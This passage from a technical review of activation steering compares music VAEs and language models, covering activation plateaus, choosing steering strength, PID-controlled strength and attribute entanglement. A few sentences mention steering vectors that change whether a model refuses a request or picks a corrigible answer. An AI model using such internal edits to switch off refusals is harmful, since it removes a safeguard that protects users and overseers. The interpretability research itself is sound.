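They computed this at 50 values of α and divided by d(1), so that every curve ends at 1.

They first tried six pairs of prompts in the smallest model. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended with "very" and the other with "in". For this pair and two others that they considered dissimilar, the output changed little at first, then sharply, then little again. The difference between the model's scores for the two most likely next words followed much the same curve. For the other three pairs, whose prompts were similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

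They conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. Dividing by d(1) stretches even a tiny overall change to full height, so the straight line for similar prompts such as "mist" and "dust" probably shows small variations inside one region rather than a smooth blend.

These regions also may not follow meaning. The dissimilar pairs include "to call her" and "to call him", which mean nearly the same thing, but "her" is most likely followed by "mom" and "him" by the end of the sentence. The similar pairs include "pages of" and "pages in". The regions seem to depend on how the text is likely to continue, as one would expect from a model trained to predict the next token. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest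 that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

For the main experiment, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. They recorded the steepest slope on each path, which is equivalent to the music paper's largest step, and took the median. With 50 points, a perfectly steady change has a slope of 1 everywhere, while a jump within a single step has a slope of 49. They point out that jumps at scattered positions distort the combined curves but not the steepest slope, which the MusicVAE experiment did not account for.

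The slope increased with model size and with training. Models with random weights had nearly straight curves, so the jumps are learned. OLMo-1B's slope stopped increasing earlier in training than OLMo-7B's. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but Gemma was an exception that they do not explain.

The results for unrelated prompts are harder to interpret because only the activation at the last token moves toward B, while the other nine positions still hold the first prompt. Even at α = 1, the model therefore processes a mix of activations that no actual text would produce. The six hand-picked pairs avoid this problem because their prompts differ only in the last token, and the three dissimilar pairs among them still show jumps.

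### How the layers sharpen a boundary

Part of the effect could come from interpolating along a straight line. Most layers respond mainly to an activation's direction. If two activations have equal length and are at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast in the middle of the line between them as at the ends. But this produces only a slight bend in the curve. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, interpolated the direction along an arc in GPT-2 Large and still found plateaus for some pairs of prompts. A version of the model without the rescaling step gave almost the same curves.

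They also traced the plateaus to the layers between the interpolated activation and the point of measurement. The more layers there were, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary. Each layer seems to pull points a little toward one side or the other, and the effect compounds. If every layer widened the gap between two points at the boundary by 10%, thirty layers would widen it about 17 times.

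Shinkle and Heimersheim tested the attention steps and the MLPs separately by freezing the output of one or the other at its average over the path. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus entirely, while freezing attention made little difference. The MLPs were also much more sensitive to small changes in their input at the boundary. These results come from one 2019 model, but they agree with what Janiak and colleagues saw in Qwen2-1.5B, where interpolating after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

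Plateaus could help a language model that stores more features than its activations have dimensions. Such features interfere with one another, and ignoring small disturbances would keep that interference out of the prediction. If so, plateaus should surround the activations that real text produces and be weaker elsewhere. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They started from real activations, random points with the same mean and covariance, and artificial activations built from a sparse autoencoder's features. They then moved each one toward a random point and measured how far it moved before the output changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus.

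In a related test, Heimersheim and Mendel moved 1,000 real activations toward other real activations. The steepest change came after a distance of about 21 on average, roughly halfway to the target. It came later when they moved the activations toward random points, after about 26, or two thirds of the way. They later became less confident that models are specially sensitive to directions toward real activations, so the result for plateaus is more secure.

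*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) claims that natural activations lie in separate basins that together cover the activation space, and that successive layers push a disturbed activation back into one of them. On this view, a steering vector works when it carries an activation over the boundary into another basin. The paper examines this idea by changing whether a model refuses a request and which language it writes in.

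This seems to conflict with the smooth effects of steering in many experiments, but most of those are averages over prompts. In Panickssery and colleagues' test, for example, steering raised the average probability of the corrigible answer by 0.26. That increase could come from every question shifting by 0.26 or from about a quarter of the questions flipping to the corrigible answer.

### Many notes and one next word

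The music and language experiments measured different things, so their results are not enough to conclude that paths are smooth in music models and abrupt in language models. A melody in MusicVAE consists of 256 tokens, and each can switch at its own value of α. If 100 tokens switch at scattered points, the melody changes gradually even though each one changes abruptly. The language experiments measured one prediction at one position, so the change could not be spread over many tokens. A fairer comparison would plot either the probabilities of a single note in MusicVAE or the gradual replacement of words over a whole generated paragraph.

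The choice of endpoints also matters. No word is halfway between "very" and "in", so the only sensible prediction a model can make halfway between them is a mixture of the two continuations. But two melodies nearly always have something in between, since a composer can combine the rhythm of one with the register of the other.

When language does offer intermediate answers, models can pass through them. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a sentence that repeats the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. They then reduced the "duration" of these tokens, a number that multiplies a token's weight in attention and is normally 1. As the total duration fell from 4 to 1, the model's most likely answer went through 4, 3, 2 and 1, with continuous transitions between them. Over 200 counting tasks, they found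 on average 190% more distinct answers than if the model had always given the same one.

That change passes through every layer before it reaches the output, so having many layers doesn't always produce a single jump. Marro and colleagues also interpolated between the input vectors of "apples" and "bananas", and the model gave the color of a point between them as green. They take results like this as evidence that such points have a meaning distinct from either word. But green is a plausible color for both fruits, so the model may only have picked an answer that suits the mixture.

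Training is the most obvious difference between the two kinds of model, but its effect is less clear. A VAE's decoder receives noisy codes, and the reconstruction term trains it to produce the same melody from every point in that melody's cloud. Taken alone, this encourages plateaus. Gradual change can arise where clouds overlap, because the decoder's output there has to be a compromise between several melodies. Roberts and colleagues weakened the term that makes the clouds overlap, so MusicVAE may well have some plateaus too. The Flat-Manifold model's training directly penalizes uneven change, which next-token prediction does not.

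### Ordered change along a curve

Stable regions are compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that the days appear in order along a curve from Monday to Thursday. If each day has its own stable region, a path that passes through the regions in order will produce the days in order, even if the output changes abruptly at each boundary. The straight line from Monday to Thursday misses the regions in between, so the output skips those days.

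A path can also be gradual without being ordered. If the probability of Monday gradually falls while that of Thursday rises, there is no jump, but Tuesday and Wednesday never appear. The straight path that Sarfati and colleagues followed between number distributions was somewhat similar, in that its predictions were too wide.

The curve for weekdays is good evidence that the days appear in order, because averaging direct jumps from Monday to Thursday could never make Tuesday the most likely answer. It is weaker evidence that each transition is gradual. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 16 prompts, and 16 sharp switches from Monday to Tuesday at slightly different points would also average to a smooth slope. Janiak and colleagues intervened after the first layer, but Wurgaft and colleagues intervened near the end of the network. Their intervention left fewer layers to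 sharpen a boundary, so following the same curve at an earlier layer might produce abrupt steps.

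## Setting the strength and avoiding regions that decode badly

Interpolation runs between two pieces of music, so both ends of the path decode to something sensible. An attribute vector has no such endpoint, so the user has to decide how far to move along it. Too long a step can reach a point that decodes to nonsense, and so can a short one if the VAE's latent space has holes.

### Holes in three music VAEs

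Pati and Lerch measured how much of a latent space decodes properly. They used dMelodies, a dataset of two-bar melodies generated by a program. Each melody plays the notes of four chords in turn, and nine attributes define it: the tonic, the octave, the scale, a rhythm for each bar, and an upward or downward direction for each chord. Another program can therefore compute every attribute from the notes, or detect that an attribute has no valid value, for example when the notes fit none of the three scales.

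The three VAEs reserve one latent dimension for each attribute and differ in the extra training loss that ties the attribute to its dimension. In I-VAE, a linear classifier predicts the attribute's value from its dimension. S2-VAE trains the dimension to match the value, coded from 0 to 1. AR-VAE compares the melodies in each training batch and arranges them along the dimension in order of their values. All three reconstructed their input with more than 90% accuracy. They also did about equally well on standard measures of disentanglement, which assess how well the codes keep each attribute to its own dimension.

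Differences between the models appeared when Pati and Lerch sampled 10,000 points from the latent space, decoded them, and computed the share of valid values for each attribute. The average of these shares, called the latent density ratio, was 0.544 for S2-VAE, 0.448 for I-VAE and 0.244 for AR-VAE, so even in the best model nearly half of the values were invalid.

A model can separate an attribute's values along a dimension without offering control over the attribute. When Pati and Lerch encoded test melodies and plotted them along the same dimensions, the attribute values separated clearly in all three models. But when they decoded a grid of points from I-VAE, only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms appeared, and in a different order. The extra losses act on the codes that the encoder assigns to real melodies. The decoder only learns to rebuild melodies from those codes, and nothing in its training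 requires a particular rhythm when one coordinate changes and the others stay fixed.

A decoder that turned every code into the same valid melody would get a perfect score on this ratio, as it would on the largest-step measure of smoothness. The result also depends on where the points come from. AR-VAE's codes were not centered on the origin for the scale attribute, so points drawn around the origin could fall in holes that a user starting from a real melody would never reach. The ratio also requires a definition of validity, which free melodies lack. Any sequence of MusicVAE's tokens is playable, so a similar test of MusicVAE would need a substitute for validity, such as the 5-gram cost from the interpolation experiment.

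VAEs for text have holes too. Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, criticize earlier studies for examining only the encoder and asking only whether holes exist. Their search algorithm examines the decoder, because it directly determines the quality of the text. This makes sense because a gap between the codes of real sentences does no harm if the decoder still produces good text there, and Pati and Lerch's music models show that well-organized codes don't guarantee good output. One remedy from text models is to constrain the codes to a known manifold and move only within it, which Pati and Lerch recommend trying in music.

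### Reading and setting an attribute in language models

A probe could read mode in Aria, but steering could not properly set it, which suggests that transformers have a similar gap between reading an attribute and setting it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a clear case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A trained probe classified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but adding a difference-in-means vector at the early layers had no effect on the answer.

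A test called the logit lens predicted the effect of steering much better. It applies the model's last step, which turns the final activation into a score for each token, to the activation at an earlier layer. Billa measured the test's accuracy as how often the correct answer scored highest. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Much of this correlation comes from concepts with zero accuracy and no steering effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the five models and at least 0.84 in the other three. All the answers were single tokens, so the test may not work as well for traits that take a paragraph to express.

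Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain the gap with a formula. Let r mark the tokens that express a concept with 1 and all others with 0, let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let J be the table of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation. For a small α, adding αv changes the total probability of the marked tokens by about

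α · σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv)

where σₚ and Corrₚ are a standard deviation and a correlation weighted by p.

- Capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how much a step along v changes the output at all. Its square is a squared length under a pullback metric like the one for music decoders, but with distance measured between output probabilities.
- Responsiveness, σₚ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)) if the marked tokens have a total probability of P. It is 0.5 at P = 0.5 but only 0.1 at P = 0.01, so a concept that hardly fits the context is hard to promote.
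- Alignment, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether the change favors the marked tokens. If it is negative, steering toward the concept suppresses it.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Difference-in-means vectors had 26% more capacity than probe weights of the same length, which supports the earlier argument for steering with the mean difference even when a probe classifies better. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, the median steering result improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while concept detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

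The gap between reading a concept and steering with it also appears outside text. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) compares methods for reading concepts from the image activations of vision-language models and describes one that reads them well as "remarkably poor at steering". *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in models with several kinds of input, steering works best before the layer where probes are most accurate. In the Multitrack Music Transformer, steering duration worked best after the layer where probes were most accurate, so testing several layers is safer than relying on a rule.

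A behavior's readability still has some bearing on how reliably it can be steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviors in a Llama 2 chat model and found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the steering vector. This condition is narrower than high probe accuracy, because a probe can separate the examples along a different direction.

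So language models also have the gap, but often for a different reason from the music VAEs. I-VAE's decoder received codes that its training hadn't prepared it for. In Gemma's early layers, the added direction had no effect on the answer, which can happen even when the activation is ordinary.

Training can address the problem in both cases. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a separate input that describes features of the upcoming text. The model learned to use these descriptions to predict the next token, so users can steer it by changing an input it was trained to use. The 3-billion-parameter version could be steered more strongly than a comparable model, Pythia-2.8B, without losing fluency. Like the Flat-Manifold Music-VAE's penalty, though, this method can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

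### Choosing the strength

The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the vector v and the activations. Silberschein and colleagues had their best results with Bach at strengths of 0.10 to 0.25, using a vector scaled to the average length of an activation, while Shafran and Geva tested values up to 128 with vectors of length 1. A more useful number is the length of αv divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. A ratio of 0.17, for instance, turns the activation by less than 10° if the vector is at right angles to it.

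When the vector is a difference in means, the original α is also worth recording, because α = 1 moves an activation by exactly the distance between the two groups' averages. The number of places where the vector is added also matters. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random share of token positions in Gemma 2-2B. Repetition increased as more positions were steered, and the best strength tended to be higher when fewer were.

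The next step is to generate text or music at several strengths, including zero and negative ones, and score each output for both the attribute and its quality. A plot of effect against quality, with one point per strength, is easier to use than separate plots against α because it allows a fair comparison between vectors of different lengths. The prompts used to choose the strength should differ from those used to report the result.

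Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what such a plot should look like. They analyzed a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens, then tested the predictions on eleven language models. The presence of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as α increased. The cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, increased as

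ΔCE ≈ cα²

near α = 0, where c depends on the model and the vector. At small strengths the effect grows roughly in proportion to α, so halving α halves the effect but cuts the loss to a quarter. This favors moderate strengths.

At very large strengths the prompt stops mattering. The last rescaling step keeps only the direction of the activation, and αv eventually swamps everything else in it. The token scores then approach

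LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the rescaling and W turns activations into scores. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens for a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". This is unlike a hole in a VAE, where the output is unpredictable. Here it is much too predictable.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model's output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens, then choosing, from the strengths below it, the one with the strongest effect that keeps quality loss within a set limit. They conclude that steering always hurts overall performance, but they measure performance by how well the model predicts ordinary web text. A model steered toward joy will predict such text worse even if its own joyful writing is excellent, so a sweep over strengths should also score the steered output.

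Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which high steering strengths sometimes reduced a model's performance about as much as halving the computation used to pretrain it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that text became sharply less fluent as difference-in-means steering got stronger. The paper's alternative, which increases the model's attention to a written instruction, reduced fluency much less.

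A steered model can write fluently while ignoring the question, so fluency alone is not enough to measure quality. *From Stories to Features* (2026) scored responses separately for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and found that relevance and fluency declined as the concept score increased. AxBench combines such scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a gibberish response scores zero even if it is full of the concept.

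Steering may unavoidably have a limited effect within the usable range of strengths. Shafran and Geva examined which tokens gained probability from steering while fluency remained at 80% of its maximum. About 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the model's top 2.5%. At these strengths, steering mostly shifted probability among continuations the model might have written anyway.

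### Quality in the Multitrack Music Transformer

Prokopiou and colleagues measured the quality of steered music with a score, δ, which is the sum of how far a piece departs from the training corpus in pitch variety, the share of notes that fit a single scale, and rhythmic regularity. They consider a piece coherent if δ is 3 or less and compare a δ of about 10 to random notes.

When they steered pitch and duration together against a contrary opening, the best strengths were 0.5 to 1 for pitch and 0.5 to 0.75 for duration. They write that quality loss grew exponentially beyond 1.25, but they tested only one strength above that, 1.5, which isn't enough to establish the shape of the curve. The limit also doesn't apply to every use of the vectors. In unprompted music with one attribute steered, δ was only 0.25 when they lowered the pitch at a strength of 2, and 2.01 when they raised it. The usable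 range has to be found again for each combination of vectors and each kind of prompt.

Too much strength can even weaken the intended effect. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) applied a variant of this method to the same music model. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 lowered the average pitch from 82.1 to 78.4 and increased δ from 5.6 to 9.2.

The score should be treated with some caution. The later paper changed it so that it no longer penalizes a piece for fitting a scale too well or being too regular. A single note repeated in a steady rhythm fits a scale perfectly and is perfectly regular, so it loses points only for its lack of variety. Its δ would be 2.97, just inside the range the earlier paper calls coherent. Neither paper tested the results on listeners.

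### A dial that becomes a switch

For the effect of steering to vary smoothly with its strength, small strengths must also have small effects. They may not when the steering vector consists of features from a sparse autoencoder. Prokopiou and colleagues converted each 512-number activation at one layer into 4,096 features, added a steering vector multiplied by the steering strength λ, and kept only the 128 largest features before converting back.

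Suppose that the autoencoder keeps only the three largest features, that an activation has features of 5, 4, 3 and 0, and that steering adds 2λ to the last one. At λ = 1, the last feature reaches 2, which is still the smallest, so the autoencoder discards it. At λ = 1.6, it reaches 3.2 and replaces the third feature. Raising λ therefore has no effect until it passes 1.5, when the last feature jumps from 0 to 3 and the third drops from 3 to 0. A musician who wants the pitch to climb gradually over several bars would hear no change and then a sudden one.

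Their solution is to let the model's own activations set the strength. At every generation step t, a controller takes the average size of the 32 most important target features and subtracts it from a target that rises smoothly over the first 64 steps. The difference is the error e(t), and the strength is

λ(t) = Kₚ e(t) + Kᵢ I(t − 1) + K_d [e(t) − e(t − 1)]

limited to values from 0 to 3. I is the running total of past errors, and the K's are constants. This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the standard method for keeping a machine at a set temperature or speed. If the target features stay at zero because λ is too small, the errors add up and push λ higher until the features get through. The last term reacts to how fast the error is changing and dampens overshooting.

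For upward pitch steering, Kₚ was 1 and Kᵢ was 0.05. With a constant error of 0.5, the Kₚ term would contribute 0.5 to the strength λ and the Kᵢ term would add 0.025 per step, so λ would reach about 1 after twenty steps. The average strength was 0.66 with the Kₚ term alone, which Prokopiou and colleagues consider too low, and 1.14 with both terms.

They compared the controller with a fixed strength of 3:

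| Steering | Measure | Unsteered | Fixed strength | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch | Average pitch | 68.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Higher pitch | Quality loss δ | 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Longer notes | Average length in ticks | 8.0 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Longer notes | Quality loss δ | 3.05 | 2.84 | 8.45 |

For pitch, the controller had the same effect with an average strength of 1.15, which is 62% lower. Its music was also 5.3% closer to the training corpus by Fréchet Music Distance, though still further than unsteered music. The difference in δ is less convincing because the uncertainty ranges overlap and unsteered music scored worse than both.

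The controller made the results worse when the goal was longer notes. Much of its δ of 8.45 comes from notes outside the scale. A fixed strength of 1, about the same as the controller's average, lengthened the notes to 21.2 ticks with a δ of only 2.89. Lowering the fixed strength would therefore have worked better here. It might also explain some of the controller's improvement on pitch, but the paper doesn't report pitch results at a fixed strength near 1.15 that could rule this out.

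The steering effect also switches on less abruptly than the paper describes. Prokopiou and colleagues write that the steering signal vanishes at strengths below 1, but a fixed strength of 0.5 raised the average note length from about 8 ticks to 12.3. They also tried the smallest strength at which at least one target feature survived, which averaged 0.01. Different features probably cross the threshold at different strengths, so the effect builds in small steps as the strength increases.

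The controller also doesn't seem to reach its target. Prokopiou and colleagues capped the running total at 10, so it can add at most 0.5 to the strength. The average strength was 1.14, so the average error must have been at least about 0.64, roughly a third of the final target of 2. An error that large would bring the running total to its cap within about 16 steps and keep it there. The controller would then amount to proportional control plus a nearly constant 0.5.

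The controller's clearest benefit is that steering starts gradually. The average size of the target features never changed by more than 0.022 in one step, while an ordinary gradual increase in λ left them at zero and then made them jump. The controller can also steer a piece away from its opening and back. It recovered more of the original pitch or duration than switching the steering off did, but the paper doesn't compare it with the obvious alternative, reversing a fixed vector.

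### Off the manifold or in the wrong direction

Increasing the strength only sometimes helps when steering fails. The vector may point in the wrong direction, or a correct vector may be moving the activation too far from those that real inputs produce. These two problems can look alike at high strengths, because any vector moves the activation too far if the strength is high enough. They are easier to tell apart at the largest strength that still gives good output.

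| As the strength rises | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The output probabilities barely change | The later layers ignore the direction, or the activation is still in a stable region | Another layer, then a higher strength |
| The output changes and stays fluent, but the attribute doesn't move or moves backward | Wrong direction | Better example pairs, or a direction with more effect on the output |
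| The attribute moves as intended, then the output becomes repetitive or stops depending on the prompt | Leaving the manifold | A lower strength, the original activation length, or a curved path |
| The attribute was already near its limit at α = 0 | No room to move | Steering the other way, as a check |

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) gives an example of a wrong direction. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model toward the correct answer, but none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions.

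Several checks rule out broken code and weak steering as explanations for the failure. The same code successfully steered refusals. At a typical strength, the vector was about 17% as long as the activation, and in the runs Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but not to the right ones. The probe's confidence on a question was also unrelated to whether steering helped (r = −0.002).

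Removing the failure direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The damage therefore probably didn't come from disturbing the activations in general. Liu found that the failure direction overlaps heavily with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, and suggests that changing it disrupts the reasoning.

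The probe in this example was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common class, which would have been right 66.7% of the time. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe was 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The first probe may therefore detect a sign of reasoning that has already gone wrong, and there is no reason to expect that removing the sign would repair the reasoning. Pitch is a more favorable case because the model has to choose a pitch for every note.

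If a random vector of the same length ruins the output as badly as the steering vector does, the problem is that the step is too long. Another test that needs little compute is to steer two unrelated prompts at the same strength and compare their next-token probabilities. If these become nearly identical, the prompt no longer has much effect on the output.

Because a VAE has an encoder, it allows a check that has no direct equivalent in a language model. A user can decode the altered code and then encode the resulting melody again. If the new code is close to the altered one, the step probably stayed in a region that the decoder handles well. If it is far away, the altered code was probably in a hole, even if the melody sounds fine. If the two codes are close but the melody is no busier than before, the problem is the density vector.

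## Changing one attribute without changing others

Someone who adds a density vector to a melody usually wants its pitch and key to stay the same. But if two attributes' directions overlap, which is called entanglement, moving along one direction also changes the other attribute.

### Correlated data and overlapping definitions

Entanglement often comes from the data. Prokopiou and colleagues note that high passages in their orchestral corpus tend to have short notes, so a pitch vector computed from it also partly encodes short note length, much as White's smile vector partly encoded femininity.

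Attributes can also be entangled because of how researchers define them. This is largely how Roberts and colleagues explain why adding MusicVAE's density vector lowers 8th-note syncopation. Only notes that start on odd-numbered eighths can count as syncopated, and a bar has four of these positions, so in a bar with eight notes, at most half can count. If a note starts on every sixteenth, none has the required gap before it, so the score is zero. A very dense melody therefore cannot have a high syncopation score, whichever vector is added.

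Computing both measures on random notes can show whether their correlation comes from the data or from their definitions. Random notes follow no musical conventions, so any correlation that remains must come from the definitions. Balancing the examples can remove a correlation that comes from the data, but overlapping definitions require a different measure.

### The attribute-change matrix

A researcher can apply each vector in turn and measure how much every attribute changes. The results form a matrix with one row per vector and one column per attribute. The diagonal entries show how much each vector changes the attribute it is meant to change, and the other entries show side effects. Ideally, the diagonal entries are large and the others are near zero.

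Pati and Lerch computed such a matrix for their three VAEs. They took 1,024 test melodies and decoded six variations of each along every attribute's reserved dimension, covering the range of codes that real melodies had. If zᵢᵐ is the i-th variation along the dimension for attribute m, then

A(m, n) = the number of i from 1 to 6 for which aₙ(zᵢᵐ) ≠ aₙ(z)

where aₙ is the value of attribute n. They averaged these counts over the melodies and divided each row by its largest entry.

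AR-VAE had more side effects than I-VAE and S2-VAE, despite similar disentanglement scores. In all three models, the scale was the attribute that changed most when other dimensions moved. This pattern suggests a fragile attribute, one that almost any disturbance changes.

Dividing by the largest entry can make a weak dimension look as good as a strong one. Suppose one dimension changes its own attribute in 6 of 6 variations and another attribute in 2, while a second dimension averages only 0.3 and 0.1. Both rows become 1 and 0.33, so the original counts are useful too. The counts also don't measure the size or direction of a change. For numerical attributes, the average percentage changes that Roberts and colleagues reported are more informative.

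### Steering pitch and duration together

Prokopiou and colleagues measured the overlap between their pitch and duration vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Its absolute value averaged 0.49 across the layers and peaked at 0.81 in layer 3.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats some overlap as unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions, but this overlap can be small. Two random directions in the music model's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain a similarity of 0.49.

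Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization removes the overlap by subtracting from one vector its projection onto the other:

v_d⊥ = v_d − (v_d · v_p / ‖v_p‖²) v_p

If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the remaining duration vector has length √(1 − c²). That length is 0.87 at a similarity of 0.49 and 0.59 at a similarity of 0.81.

Prokopiou and colleagues compared four ways of combining the vectors, using 1,600 pieces generated without a musical prompt:

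| Method | Success | Quality loss δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-Schmidt, keeping the pitch vector intact | 88.5% | 2.14 |
| Simple addition | 85.2% | 2.31 |
| Gram-Schmidt, keeping the duration vector intact | 82.7% | 2.45 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization, changing both vectors | 79.3% | 2.68 |

The evidence is weak for their conclusion that pitch serves as an anchor for the other attribute. If each method produced 400 of the 1,600 pieces, the gap of 3.3 percentage points between the top two could easily be due to chance.

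Gram-Schmidt also does less than it seems to. For vectors of length 1, the combination is

α_p v_p + α_d v_d⊥ = (α_p − α_d c) v_p + α_d v_d

This is simple addition with a different pitch strength. Suppose c is −0.49, which is negative as expected if high notes tend to be short. Asking for higher and longer notes at a strength of 1 each is then the same as simple addition with a pitch strength of 1.49. No single pitch strength reproduces the method exactly, because c varies between layers, but part of the gain may come from using a higher pitch strength.

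The symmetric method may have performed poorly because of how the researchers implemented it. They took the new axes from a singular value decomposition of the two vectors. For vectors of equal length, these axes lie along the sum and the difference of the originals, so neither is a pitch direction or a duration direction.

In a harder test, they steered both attributes against the opening 16 beats, using only the version of Gram-Schmidt that keeps pitch intact:

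| Opening | Steered toward | Success | Quality loss δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, short notes | High, long notes | 96.1% | 3.03 |
| Low, long notes | High, short notes | 90.6% | 1.33 |
| High, long notes | Low, short notes | 85.6% | 2.59 |
| High, short notes | Low, long notes | 82.2% | 5.80 |

Prokopiou and colleagues attribute the loss of 5.80 to the difficulty of working against a very high opening. But the losses in the table look more like the product of two separate effects. Lengthening notes gives a little over twice the loss of shortening them, whichever way the pitch moves, and lowering the pitch gives about 1.9 times the loss of raising it. Entanglement doesn't explain this pattern well, because low, long notes should be a common combination in a corpus where high notes tend to be short.

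Changing two attributes together is also a different task from changing one without affecting the other. To test the second task, the researchers would have to report how much duration changes when they steer only pitch, and how much pitch changes when they steer only duration.

### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

A steering vector's side effects depend on how the later layers use the activation. Suppose these layers decode pitch along the readout direction (1, 0) and duration along (0.6, 0.8). A step then changes each attribute by the step's dot product with that attribute's readout direction.

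- The step (0.8, −0.6) changes pitch by 0.8 and duration by 0.
- The step (0, 1) changes pitch by 0 and duration by 0.8.

These vectors control the two attributes independently, even though their cosine similarity is −0.6. Gram-Schmidt would replace the duration vector (0, 1) with (0.48, 0.64), which is at right angles to the pitch vector. The new vector still changes duration by 0.8, but it also changes pitch by 0.48, so orthogonalizing here creates the side effect it was supposed to remove. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates the same arrangement with features for "cat" and "happy". The vectors that write the features overlap, but the features don't interfere because each readout is at right angles to the other feature's vector.

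Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out the condition for independence at a language model's last layer. The probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to

exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the output vector for the word. If someone multiplies every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, all the predictions stay the same, but the angles between the vectors generally change. The predictions therefore can't determine which angles are meaningful.

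Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely. English or French and male or female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English or French and English or Russian are not. A steering vector λ_W for concept W leaves a separable concept Z alone if

λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0

where γ_W and γ_Z are the concepts' readout directions, estimated from differences between output vectors such as those for "queen" and "king". The steering vector has to be at right angles to the other concept's readout direction, as in the example above. Its angle to the other concept's steering vector doesn't matter.

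To find such vectors, they proposed a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which separable concepts are at right angles:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The corresponding steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

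In Llama 2 7B, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. Many of the exceptions made sense. Capitalization, for example, overlapped with switching from French to German, which capitalizes all nouns. Steering from male to female after prompts such as "Long live the" raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king", but hardly changed the probability of "King" relative to "king".

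This argument, like other mathematical arguments for linear structure, applies only to the last layer. A change made earlier still has to pass through several nonlinear layers. The covariance formula is also one of several choices that meet the condition. Still, the distinction between writing and reading a concept applies more widely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that steering vectors and probes are different kinds of object, and that turning one into the other requires choosing an inner product.

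### Side effects in language models

Experiments with personality traits confirm that making steering vectors perpendicular isn't enough to change one trait without changing others. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered the five standard personality dimensions and had a language model score the text from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, the intended trait's score differed by an average of 3.1 points between positive and negative steering, and so did the score of the most affected other trait. After they made all five vectors perpendicular, the average difference was still 3.1 points for the intended trait and 2.9 for the most affected other trait.

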